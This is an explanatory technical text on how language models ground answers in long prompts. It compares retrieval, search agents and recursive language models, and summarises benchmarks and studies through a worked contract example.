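It is uncertain how far this carries over to frontier models. The largest model in the first experiment had only 750 million parameters, and the test questions were short, which by itself favours models trained on short texts. Developers also usually do most of the training on short texts and lengthen the window afterwards, partly to avoid this kind of loss. But some released models show signs of the same trade-off. Microsoft's Phi-3 came in versions with 4K and 128K windows, and the open model OLMo 3 in versions with 8K and 65K windows. Both longer-window versions did consistently worse on ordinary short questions, even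 though they had additional training.

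## Grounding: answers that rest on the supplied material

An answer is grounded when the material supplied with the question supports every claim in it. People who give a model a contract, a medical record or a set of search results usually want this kind of answer, because they can check it against the text.

Suppose clause 8 of a company's contract with a supplier lets either side end the contract with 30 days' notice, and a later amendment raises the notice period to 90 days. An employee asks a model for the notice period, and the software includes the original contract in the prompt but not the amendment. The model answers "30 days" and cites clause 8. The prompt fully supports that answer, but if the company relies on it, its notice will arrive 60 days too late.

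### Grounding, truth and completeness

If the model had based its answer of "90 days" on what is usual in such contracts, the answer would have been true but not grounded. The answer "Either side can end the contract" would have been true and grounded, but it would have left out the notice period the employee wanted.

Testers therefore have to score these properties separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, labels each claim in an answer twice, once for where the claim came from and once for whether it is correct. For completeness, the usual pair of measures is

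$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{claims made}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant facts stated}}{\text{relevant facts in the material}}$$

Many grounding scores measure only precision, so a model can score well by claiming very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested this on 7,253 strategy decisions from Formula 1 races, where the data are complete enough to list every relevant fact. The frontier model with the highest precision stated only 46% of the relevant facts, and the ranking of the models changed when the score included coverage.

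Answer length distorts scores in the same way. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions briefly, normally and in detail. The short answers seemed better grounded, but the advantage disappeared after a correction for length. The result is a reason for caution, but 50 questions are too few to measure the effect reliably.

### Claims of absence

Suppose the employee also asks whether anything in the file forbids subcontracting. Let the file consist of passages $p_1$ to $p_N$, and let $B(p)$ mean that passage $p$ contains a ban. Then

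$$\text{the file contains a ban: } \exists i\; B(p_i) \qquad \text{the file contains no ban: } \forall i\; \neg B(p_i)$$

A limited window affects claims of absence more than any others, because the model needs only one passage to show that a ban exists but all *N* passages to show that none does.

The agent in the earlier worked budget had 822,000 tokens free for documents. If the contract file runs to 1.2 million tokens, 378,000 of them do not fit in the prompt. A single ban at a random place in the file has a 31.5% chance of being left out. Anything the model finds in the 822,000 tokens that fit is as well supported as before.

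The model can still make a narrower claim, such as "nothing in the 40 documents supplied forbids subcontracting". But to warn the employee that other documents exist, it needs that information in its prompt. Harnesses can supply it by listing the documents they left out.

Without such a list, a model may not detect the gap. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The prompts averaged only 5K tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. Inserted lines were much easier to find. When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter* to poems, all three models they tried found nearly every one.

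Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing lines because of the attention mechanism, since a missing line has no key for a query to match. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a placeholder in each gap, which fits this explanation. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the tested models had the complete text for comparison, which a model that receives a contract without its amendment does not.

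### Invented answers in long prompts

A model can also make the opposite mistake and describe something that isn't in the file. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how often this happens at three input lengths. Roig generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known and no second model had to judge the responses. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details missing from one particular document. The correct answer to both kinds was that the information wasn't there.

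The table gives the share of these questions that a selection of models got wrong, at whichever randomness setting suited each model best.

| Model (% wrong) | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |

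At 32K tokens, the median of the 35 models was around 25%, and only seven models stayed below 10%. At 200K, none of the 11 remaining models stayed below 10%. Most models got worse as the context grew, but some improved between 32K and 128K. GLM 4.6 did reasonably well at 128K but very badly at 200K, so a buyer who tested it only at 128K would not have seen the problem.

Being good at finding facts did not stop a model from giving wrong answers when the information was missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about a single document at 32K, but gave wrong answers to 53% of the questions about missing information.

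Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, tested only open models, so the rates don't carry over to GPT-6 Astra or current Claude models. The rates also depend heavily on the test set. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study with the same method, Qwen3 Next invented answers 40.9% of the time at 32K, compared with 7.0% in the later study. The sharp rise in GLM 4.6's rate is more robust, since it also appeared in the earlier study, where the rate went from 10.2% to 78.6%.

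### Missing, overlooked and confused passages

If the employee gets the answer "30 days", the amendment may not have been in the prompt. In that case a better model wouldn't help, because the fault is in how the software chose the material.

The amendment may also have been in the prompt, on page 640, but the model still answered from clause 8 on page 3. In Roig's tests, the answer was always in the prompt, yet Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on single-document questions fell from 93% at 32K tokens to 82% at 200K.

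Or the file may contain an unsigned draft of the amendment with a notice period of 60 days. If the model answers "60 days", it has used a distractor. This error is harder to catch than an invented figure, because a reviewer who searches the file for "60 days' notice" will find it.

### Sufficient context

A tester has to know whether the prompt contained enough information to answer the question in order to tell a missing passage from an overlooked one. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question $Q$ as having sufficient context $C$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

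The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so software can apply it while a system is running. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 question-context pairs, and its labels matched the human labels 93% of the time. Labels based on whether the known right answer appeared in the context matched only 81% of the time.

However, sufficient context can still lead to a wrong answer. The original contract alone counts as sufficient because it gives a definite notice period. A sufficiency check would catch a file with two contradictory notice periods and no sign of which applies, but it can't catch an amendment that the software left out.

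The researchers also found that models declined to answer less often once they had some context, whether or not it was sufficient:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is welcome, because documents let a model answer questions that it couldn't answer before. But when the context was insufficient, models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. The leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right.

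Developers have since replaced all three models. Roig's questions about missing information tested somewhat newer models in a similar way, and many of them also answered when they should have declined.

### Conflicts with learned knowledge

If the amendment defines a month as 28 days, a model trained on many contracts that use calendar months may still count calendar months and get the deadline wrong. Several studies from 2021 onward reported that models follow what they learned in training over the supplied text when the two conflict.

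More recent evidence suggests the effect can be small. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had nine open models write text from structured facts, some of them deliberately false. The models were less faithful to the false facts, by about 1% of the rating scale. Telling them to treat the false facts as authoritative didn't make them more faithful.

Even that small gap may come from how faithfulness was measured. The main judge was another language model, Kimi K3, and the gap was three to four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts. A comparison with human ratings showed that the judges were biased towards true inputs, by several times the gap that remained. Earlier findings of a strong conflict effect may therefore be partly due to the same bias, if they also relied on model judges. But the effect could be larger in long files, because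 applying a definition from hundreds of pages earlier is much harder than writing out a few given facts.

The model also has to distinguish material that settles a question from material that merely makes a claim about it, because the prompt shouldn't always override what the model learned in training. The parties to a contract can define a month however they like, so the model should follow the contract's definition. But if an employee writes "since the law requires only a week's notice" and this is false, the model should correct it.

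### Errors that persist in the history

If the model told the employee at turn 3 that the notice period was 30 days, that answer is still in the window at turn 40, when the employee uploads the amendment and asks for a termination letter. The model may copy the figure from its earlier answer into the letter. The letter is then grounded in a loose sense, because the figure is in the prompt. A useful definition of grounding therefore can't count the model's earlier output as supplied material.

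Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this problem in an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces the report's account of how the agent worked. The context held a list of goals and the agent's past actions, which the harness replaced with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out errors.

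In later remakes of *Pokémon Blue*, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard. The original game has no such item, but the agent became fixated on it. Probably, knowledge of the remakes entered the list of goals, and the agent then treated the goal as a fact about the game.

The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information that gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and notes that it can take a very long time to undo. In one case the agent deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would transport it elsewhere. The second instance was meant to catch errors, but the report lists it among the causes of these fixations. Both instances read the same context, so an error in the goals could mislead both.

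That is one agent playing one game, with no control group. In an article on long contexts, Drew Breunig describes a more systematic test, in which Microsoft and Salesforce researchers split complete prompts into pieces and sent them over several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The researchers found that models often attempted an answer before they had all the information and then relied too much on that attempt. These models are also from 2025 or earlier.

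### How FACTS Grounding works

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, the best-known grounding benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32K tokens, a request that can be answered from the document, and an instruction to use nothing else. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether the document supports the whole response. They also reject evasive responses, such as "the company faced challenges" in reply to a question about why revenue fell. The final score is the average of the two models' results.

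A response fails if even one of its claims is unsupported. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 30 claims passes only 55% of the time.

These are some of the scores from December 2025, beside the same models' scores on factual questions without any documents:

| Model | Grounding (%) | Facts from memory (%) |
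|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

A model that remembers many facts isn't necessarily good at keeping to a document, and newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Doroshenko (2026), writing in the personal newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17% as of 25 March 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the other current flagship models.

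The judges are a serious weakness. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses, and the published rates imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it accepted | Grounded responses it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Gemini accepted about half of the responses that human raters had found ungrounded. If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a perfectly grounded model would score only about 78%, so GPT-5.2 might already be close to the highest achievable score. But the error rates probably vary between models. The top four models in December also came from the developers of the two judges, and models tend to favour their own output. Using two judges reduces that bias but may not remove it.

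Scores from the first version aren't comparable because it used three different judges. Neither version has documents longer than 32K tokens, about 3% of a million-token window, so a good score isn't evidence that a model's answers stay grounded when that window is full.

### What a citation establishes

Many systems attach a citation to each claim, such as "clause 8" with a link to the page. Ordinary software can check that the page exists and that the quoted words appear on it. A human or another model has to judge whether those words support the claim, because a model could cite clause 8 correctly and still misread it.

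Even a citation that fully supports its claim covers only the passage it points to. The employee who clicks on "clause 8" will find "30 days", as the model claimed, but no mention of the amendment. The citation also does not prove that the model took its answer from that passage. The model may have answered from memory or from an earlier turn and then looked for a passage that matched.

When a model says that something is absent from the supplied material, it can't cite a passage as evidence. The closest equivalent is a list of the documents the model received, with any gaps marked. A reviewer can compare this list with the full file and see, for example, that the model never received an amendment, although the list doesn't prove that the model read the other documents carefully.

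### When the model should decline

Declining is right when a wrong answer would do enough harm to outweigh the chance of a useful one. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost $c$, and declining be worth 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, it should answer only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. For a casual question where a mistake does half as much harm as a correct answer does good, 33% is enough.

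Estimating $p$ is the difficult part. Joren and colleagues combined the model's own estimate of its confidence with the sufficiency label, and let the operator set the threshold below which the system declines to answer. On one set of questions, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of them. On another, the label did not help the smaller model Gemma. Models the researchers trained to write "I don't know" still invented answers more often than they declined.

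A simpler rule would be to decline whenever the context is insufficient. That would lose the 35% to 62% of such answers that were correct, which matters if the user wants to know something about the world. But if the user wants to know what a particular file contains, an answer from the model's training is of little use even when it is true.

A partial answer is often best. If the prompt contains only the original contract, the model could tell the employee that clause 8 sets a notice period of 30 days, that it received no amendments, and that someone should check for any before the company sends notice.

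## Choosing what goes into the prompt

In the contract example, the software placed the original contract in the prompt and left out the amendment. With a large archive, the software has to leave out nearly everything. Suppose a company keeps 10,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens. The agent in the worked budget had 822,000 tokens free, enough for 274 documents, or 2.7% of the archive.

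In many products, a retrieval system picks the passages that go into the prompt for each question before the model starts to answer. The model can also choose them itself, either by searching the archive or by writing code that works through it.

### How retrieval works

The software first splits the documents into passages, because the relevant clause may be a small part of a contract. At 500 tokens per passage, the archive becomes 60,000 passages. Splitting can separate a clause from the information needed to interpret it. If an amendment contains the words "clause 8 now reads 90 days" but the supplier's name appears only on its cover page, the passage with the new period doesn't identify the supplier. Developers therefore often let neighbouring passages overlap, or attach the document's title and date to each one.

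The software then builds an index so that it doesn't have to reread the archive for every question. A word index lists the passages that contain each word. The usual scoring method, BM25, dates from the 1990s and scores a passage higher if it contains more of the question's words, with rare words counting most. A word's weight is roughly ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word found in 60 of the 60,000 passages has a weight of 6.9, one found in 6,000 has a weight of 2.3, and one found in all of them has a weight of zero.

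An embedding index compares meanings instead. A neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The models that Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* produce vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The software turns the question into a vector $u$ in the same way and scores each passage by the dot product of $u$ with the passage's vector $v$:

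$$u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d$$

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's embedding models costs $0.02 per million tokens. At that price, embedding the whole archive once would cost 60 cents.

Word indexes are good at matching exact names and part numbers but poor at matching paraphrases. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in a small test collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a word-matching method, fell by more than 89%, and the score of the embedding model Qwen3 fell by 38.9%. Many systems search both a word index and an embedding index and merge the results.

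The software ranks the passages by score and keeps perhaps the best 100. A slower model can then re-rank these by reading each one together with the question. This helps because the embedding model computed each passage's vector before anyone asked the question, so the vector can't reflect what that question needs. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents of a small collection along with 1,000 questions, and it matched every question to the right documents. The best embedding model's top two results included fewer than 60% of the right documents.

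Re-ranking 100 passages means reading 50,000 tokens, while re-ranking the whole archive would mean reading 30 million. However, re-ranking only the top 100 cannot recover a relevant passage that the initial search ranked 101st or lower.

Finally, the software keeps the best 20 passages, about 10,000 tokens, and arranges them. Since models tend to use the start and end of a prompt best, some developers put the strongest passages there. Others keep the passages in their original order. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yu, Xu and Akkiraju in which retrieval that kept the original order did better than putting everything in the prompt, and used fewer tokens.

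### Recall at k

The standard measure of retrieval is recall at *k*, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the *k* highest-ranked ones. If $R$ is the set of relevant passages and $T_k$ the set of the top *k*, then

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|R \cap T_k|}{|R|}$$

If four passages in the archive are relevant to a question and three of them are in the top 20, recall at 20 is 75%. A larger *k* can raise recall and never lowers it, but it adds distractors and cost.

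A high average can hide a lot of incomplete answers. Suppose that the deadline for ending a contract depends on the original clause, the amendment and a definition of "month", and that the system finds each of these passages with a probability of 0.9. If the three chances are independent, all three passages arrive with a probability of

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

For questions that need three passages, a system that finds each one independently 90% of the time supplies the complete evidence only 73% of the time. To reach 95%, it would have to find each passage 98.3% of the time. If the misses aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 70%, when the system never misses more than one passage per question, to 90%, when it always finds either all three or none.

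Some passages are hard to find by searching with the original question. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of a worker who asks what happens if a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its limit is set to 200. The answer requires the definition of the limit, the robot's stopping behaviour and how the control system interprets both. A search for the worker's words may find only one of these, and an answer based on it could still sound complete.

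### What a single vector can't represent

The embedding method also has a mathematical limit. Each question should retrieve its own set of relevant documents, and a collection of *n* documents contains a very large number of possible sets of size *k*. Weller and colleagues asked how many numbers a vector needs for every such set to be the top *k* results for some question.

They require each relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, which leaves some margin for noise. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

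$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, two questions with different sets of relevant documents must have query vectors at least 2γ apart, because closer vectors would rank the documents too similarly. Each set needs its own vector, and only a limited number of vectors can be that far apart in *d* dimensions.

With γ at 0.1, covering every set of 20 among the archive's 60,000 passages takes at least 75 dimensions, far fewer than current models have. Covering every set of 1,000 takes about 2,100, which is more than some of the tested models have. A request such as "list every contract with a price-adjustment clause" could well have 1,000 relevant passages. However, the theorem covers all possible sets, nearly all of which nobody will ever ask for, and it can't be used to predict which questions will fail.

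It is also only a lower bound. To see what vectors could achieve at best, Weller and colleagues skipped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair from about 4 million documents. By this estimate, the company's archive is well within the limit for questions with two relevant passages.

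Actual embedding models do much worse. For their LIMIT test, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short texts about what people like, such as "Jon likes apples", and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two relevant texts among the 50,000. The leading embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall even at *k* = 100, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. Training one embedding model on similar examples barely helped.

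The theorem doesn't fully explain this result. Models with thousands of dimensions failed on a version with only 46 texts, even with 20 results allowed, although optimised vectors can handle that version in 12 dimensions. The problem there must lie in what the models learn to put into their vectors, and Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the architecture. Whatever the cause, a good score on a public benchmark doesn't guarantee that a system will find simple facts in a company's own files.

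One remedy is to store several vectors per passage, typically one per token. The software then matches each word of the question with its best counterpart in the passage and adds up the scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026), Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues construct collections for which single vectors would need exponential size, while sets of vectors need only polynomial size. On a benchmark built from these collections, models with several vectors consistently did better than single-vector models and gained much more from further training. However, storing several vectors takes more space, and the multi-vector model that Weller and colleagues tried was still far from solving LIMIT.

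### Agents that search and read

A retrieval system of this kind searches once, while an agent can search, read what it finds and search again with better terms. The agent can use an index or search the raw files with ordinary commands, which *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) calls direct corpus interaction.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The documents are text files on a disk, and the prompt contains only the question and the file names. The agent can search the files for a word and get back the matching lines with their line numbers. It can then read up to 8,000 characters around a match. In one run, it had to translate a sentence from Kalamang using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence, read 36 lines around a match and looked up further examples. When the conversation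 reached a set length, the harness compacted it and the agent carried on.

Belcak and colleagues compared this agent with the same model given the full documents in its prompt. LOONG has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of documents that average around 100,000 tokens. The agents in the table worked within a 32,000-token limit. The costs come from the published totals at list prices.

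| Test and model | Score, full input | Score, agent | Cost per question, full input | Cost per question, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 80.2 | $0.85 | $0.31 |
| LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 84.0 | $0.68 | $0.16 |
| AA-LCR, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0 | 80.0 | $0.52 | $0.30 |
| AA-LCR, GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 83.0 | $0.38 | $0.11 |

The agents did better for less money, but probably not only because their contexts were shorter. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 4,000 tokens per question as an agent, but fewer than 100 when it had the full input. A model that reasoned at length over the full input might have narrowed the gap.

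On a third test, LongBench v2, the two methods scored about the same, at 68.0% and 67.6% for Opus 4.5 and 70.8% and 72.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is doubtful because some inputs run to about 2 million words, more than fits in either model's window. GPT-5.6 Sol's full-input runs also used only about 18,000 uncached tokens per question, which looks too low for the documents to have been in the prompt.

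Agents still depend on good search tools. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents, tested various agents with different retrieval systems. Better retrieval made the answers more accurate and reduced the number of searches the agents needed.

An agent can use the same method to retrieve information from its own earlier work. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can search its earlier context windows, a feature that was experimental at launch.

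### Recursive language models

Searching works when a few passages contain the answer. It doesn't help with a question that depends on every line, such as how many of 5,000 customer complaints are about late delivery when many of them never use the word "late".

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a design that keeps the input outside the context window. The software loads the whole input into a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the question and a few facts about the variable, such as its length. The model then writes code to look at parts of the variable, and the software runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output.

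The code can also call a language model. For the complaints, the model could write a loop that sends them to a second model in batches of 50, with a request to identify those about late delivery, and adds up the results. This would take 100 calls, none of which needs a long prompt, and the total would be stored in another variable. Most coding agents can also delegate work to other models, but they have to write out each request, whereas here a few lines of code can launch thousands. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that this design avoids compacting the input at all.

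The recursion depth is the number of levels of these calls. At depth 0, the model has only the code session. At depth 1, its code can call ordinary language models, and at depth 2 those models get code sessions of their own.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. They took 150 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* and supplied 1,000 documents with each question, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens per question. Answering requires information from several of the documents. Their second test, OOLONG-Pairs, has only 20 questions and inputs of 32,000 tokens. The model has to infer the category of every entry in a list, then name all pairs of entries that meet a condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed.

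| Method, with GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | Average cost | OOLONG-Pairs (F1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the prompt | 0.0 (too long) | – | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Agent with BM25 search | 51.0 | $0.71 | 24.7 | $0.75 |
| Summarising agent | 70.5 | $0.57 | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, reading from files | 94.0 | not given | 4.8 | not given |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 88.0 | $0.44 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
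| Recursive model, depth 1 | 91.3 | $0.99 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 92.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Recursion brought no clear benefit on the research questions. An ordinary coding agent that read from files did as well, since the difference between 94% and 92% could easily be chance with 150 questions. On the pairs, the same agent scored 4.8, while the deepest recursive model scored 76.0.

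The summarising agent reads until its window is full, writes a summary and reads on. Its score of 70.5 shows that summaries can preserve the few facts a research question needs, even when the much smaller GPT-5-nano writes them. The agent scored only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, probably because GPT-5 can't do this task in one pass. Plain GPT-5 got the same score at about the same cost, and the inputs took up only an eighth of its 272,000-token window, so the agent may never have had to summarise. The 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that summaries destroy the detail needed to compare all pairs, although Zhang and colleagues argue that summarising suits such tasks badly.

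At depth 1, costs on the research questions also varied widely, with an average of $0.99 and a standard deviation of $1.22, because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, the same design reached only 44.7% on the research questions and 23.1 on the pairs, partly because the model made more coding errors.

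A small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), got less favourable results. It tested the design on two other open models, with 20 questions per test and one run each. On a simple needle test, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100% without recursion, 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while the average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one failed run, the model had to find the "magic numbers" hidden in a text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training.

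On OOLONG, the test from which Zhang and colleagues derived their pairs task, DeepSeek improved from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, but Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60%. Even DeepSeek's improvement is doubtful because, according to Wang's notes, the plain model had found the answers in an early run but scored zero for writing them in the wrong format. The evidence for recursion is therefore strongest when the task draws on the whole input and the model writes reliable code.

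### The argument that selection will disappear

All these methods exist because the material doesn't fit in the window, or because a full window is slow, expensive or unreliable. Some people expect larger windows to make them unnecessary. The argument needs four premises:

1. Context windows will outgrow the material.
2. Models will use everything in the window well.
3. The cost will be acceptable.
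4. There will be no reason to withhold any of the material.

If all four conditions hold for a particular use, the software can put everything in the prompt. Otherwise, it still needs a way to choose what to include. Each condition holds for some uses but not others, so they are best judged separately.

### Whether windows will outgrow the material

Context windows have grown nearly 500-fold since GPT-3, and another increase of that size would let them fit the 30-million-token archive many times over. Many collections already fit. For example, the manuals Hamilton and colleagues used for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot total about 248,000 tokens.

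But context windows have largely stopped growing at about a million tokens because of memory and computing demands that are even greater for larger windows. At 328 kB per token, the KV cache of Llama 3 70B would take 9.8 TB for the whole archive, filling more than 120 chips of 80 GB each for a single conversation. With the stronger compression in DeepSeek-V2, the cache would still take about 2 TB. Full attention over 30 million tokens would also require 900 times as many comparisons as over one million. Developers may find designs that need less memory and computation, but most companies will keep adding documents in the meantime.

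Hamilton and colleagues took their questions from a benchmark that drew on federal safety regulations as well as the three manuals. They left out the regulations so that the material would fit in the models' context windows.

### Whether models will use all of it well

The best evidence for this premise is GPT-6 Astra's high score on the eight-needle test and the results from the machine manuals. Hamilton and colleagues asked two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, 162 questions each. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals in the prompt, compared with 65.4% when an embedding index chose the passages and about 61% when a word index did. The difference between full input and the embedding index is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

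However, the two methods sometimes failed on different questions. Full input was right and embedding retrieval wrong in 52 of the 324 cases, and the reverse was true in 27. In those 27 cases, the full prompt included everything in the manuals, so a missing passage can't explain the error. A system that always picked the better of the two answers would have scored 81.5%.

Another model, GPT-5 Pro, judged the answers against an answer key. Some expected answers relied on information that wasn't in the manuals, and GPT-5 Pro marked "can't be determined" wrong even when that was the correct response. This lowered every method's score.

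On LOONG, full input did worse than agents, which seems to contradict these results. One difference is that the retrieval system for the manuals searched only once, whereas the agents could search again when something was missing. Full input may therefore be better than a single search but worse than repeated searching, though nobody seems to have tested all three with the same models and questions.

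The stronger objection is that finding passages is the easy part. Models that recall facts almost perfectly still lose track of long series of changes. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with inputs that took up an eighth of its window. OpenAI has since released better models, but good recall scores alone can't show that they have overcome this weakness.

### Whether the cost will be acceptable

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens. A full million-token prompt therefore costs

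$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$10$$

and a selection of 10,000 tokens costs $0.10, before caching discounts. For 1,000 questions a day, that is $10,000 or $100. The surcharge for prompts above 272,000 tokens doubles the larger figures.

Sending the full input can be worth the higher price when a wrong answer would be expensive. In the machine-manual study, a question cost an average of 11.8 cents with the full input and about 0.45 cents with retrieval, a 26-fold difference. Full input produced 7.7 more correct answers per 100 questions, so each additional correct answer cost about $1.50. That is a low price if the question is how to stop a robot safely. Full-input answers didn't take noticeably longer to arrive.

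Caching reduces the cost difference further. At Astra's cached rate, rereading a million tokens costs $1 before the surcharge, which is ten times the cost of a fresh selection rather than a hundred times. Hamilton and colleagues put the same three manuals in the same order at the start of every prompt, which is ideal for caching, but their costs match the full price. A 90% discount would have reduced the cost ratio from 26 to about three.

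The discount depends on the text staying the same, though. If someone edits a document near the start of the prompt, the provider has to recompute the keys and values for everything after the edit. Full input therefore works well for a stable manual with many readers and poorly for an archive that changes every hour. For cases in between, Hamilton and colleagues suggest either using retrieval by default and full input only for difficult questions, or first identifying the machine and then loading just its manual.

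### Whether there will be reasons to withhold material

The fourth premise holds when a person asks a model about their own notes, or when a lawyer asks about one client's file. Everyone involved is allowed to see all the material, and leaving any of it out of the prompt could only hide evidence.

Loading the whole archive into the prompt fails for most companies, because their archives contain personnel files, salaries and legal advice that only some employees may read. A larger window doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since the easiest way to use one is to load everything.

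Confidential text can't leak from the prompt if the operator leaves it out. If the operator instead loads everything and tells the model not to reveal the confidential parts, confidentiality depends on the model following that instruction in every answer, however the user phrases the question.

Leaving text out can also improve the quality of the output. Near-copies can mislead a model, so dropping superseded drafts may help more than adding context, as long as the software can identify the current version.

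This is the only one of the four premises that progress in AI can't make true. The other three already hold for small, stable collections with a single class of reader, and selection may well disappear for those collections. All four premises are in doubt for the company's archive.

### What selection decides unseen

The employee would have given the same answer, "30 days", if no amendment had existed. Someone has to compare the selected passages with the archive to discover an omission like this.

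Operators can estimate how often retrieval misses relevant passages by measuring recall on questions for which an expert has already marked every relevant passage. But such tests cover very few of the questions people might ask. Weller and colleagues point out that one well-known test set has 325,000 documents and 3,357 questions, each with 20 relevant documents, while the number of possible sets of 20 documents is about 7 × 10⁹¹.

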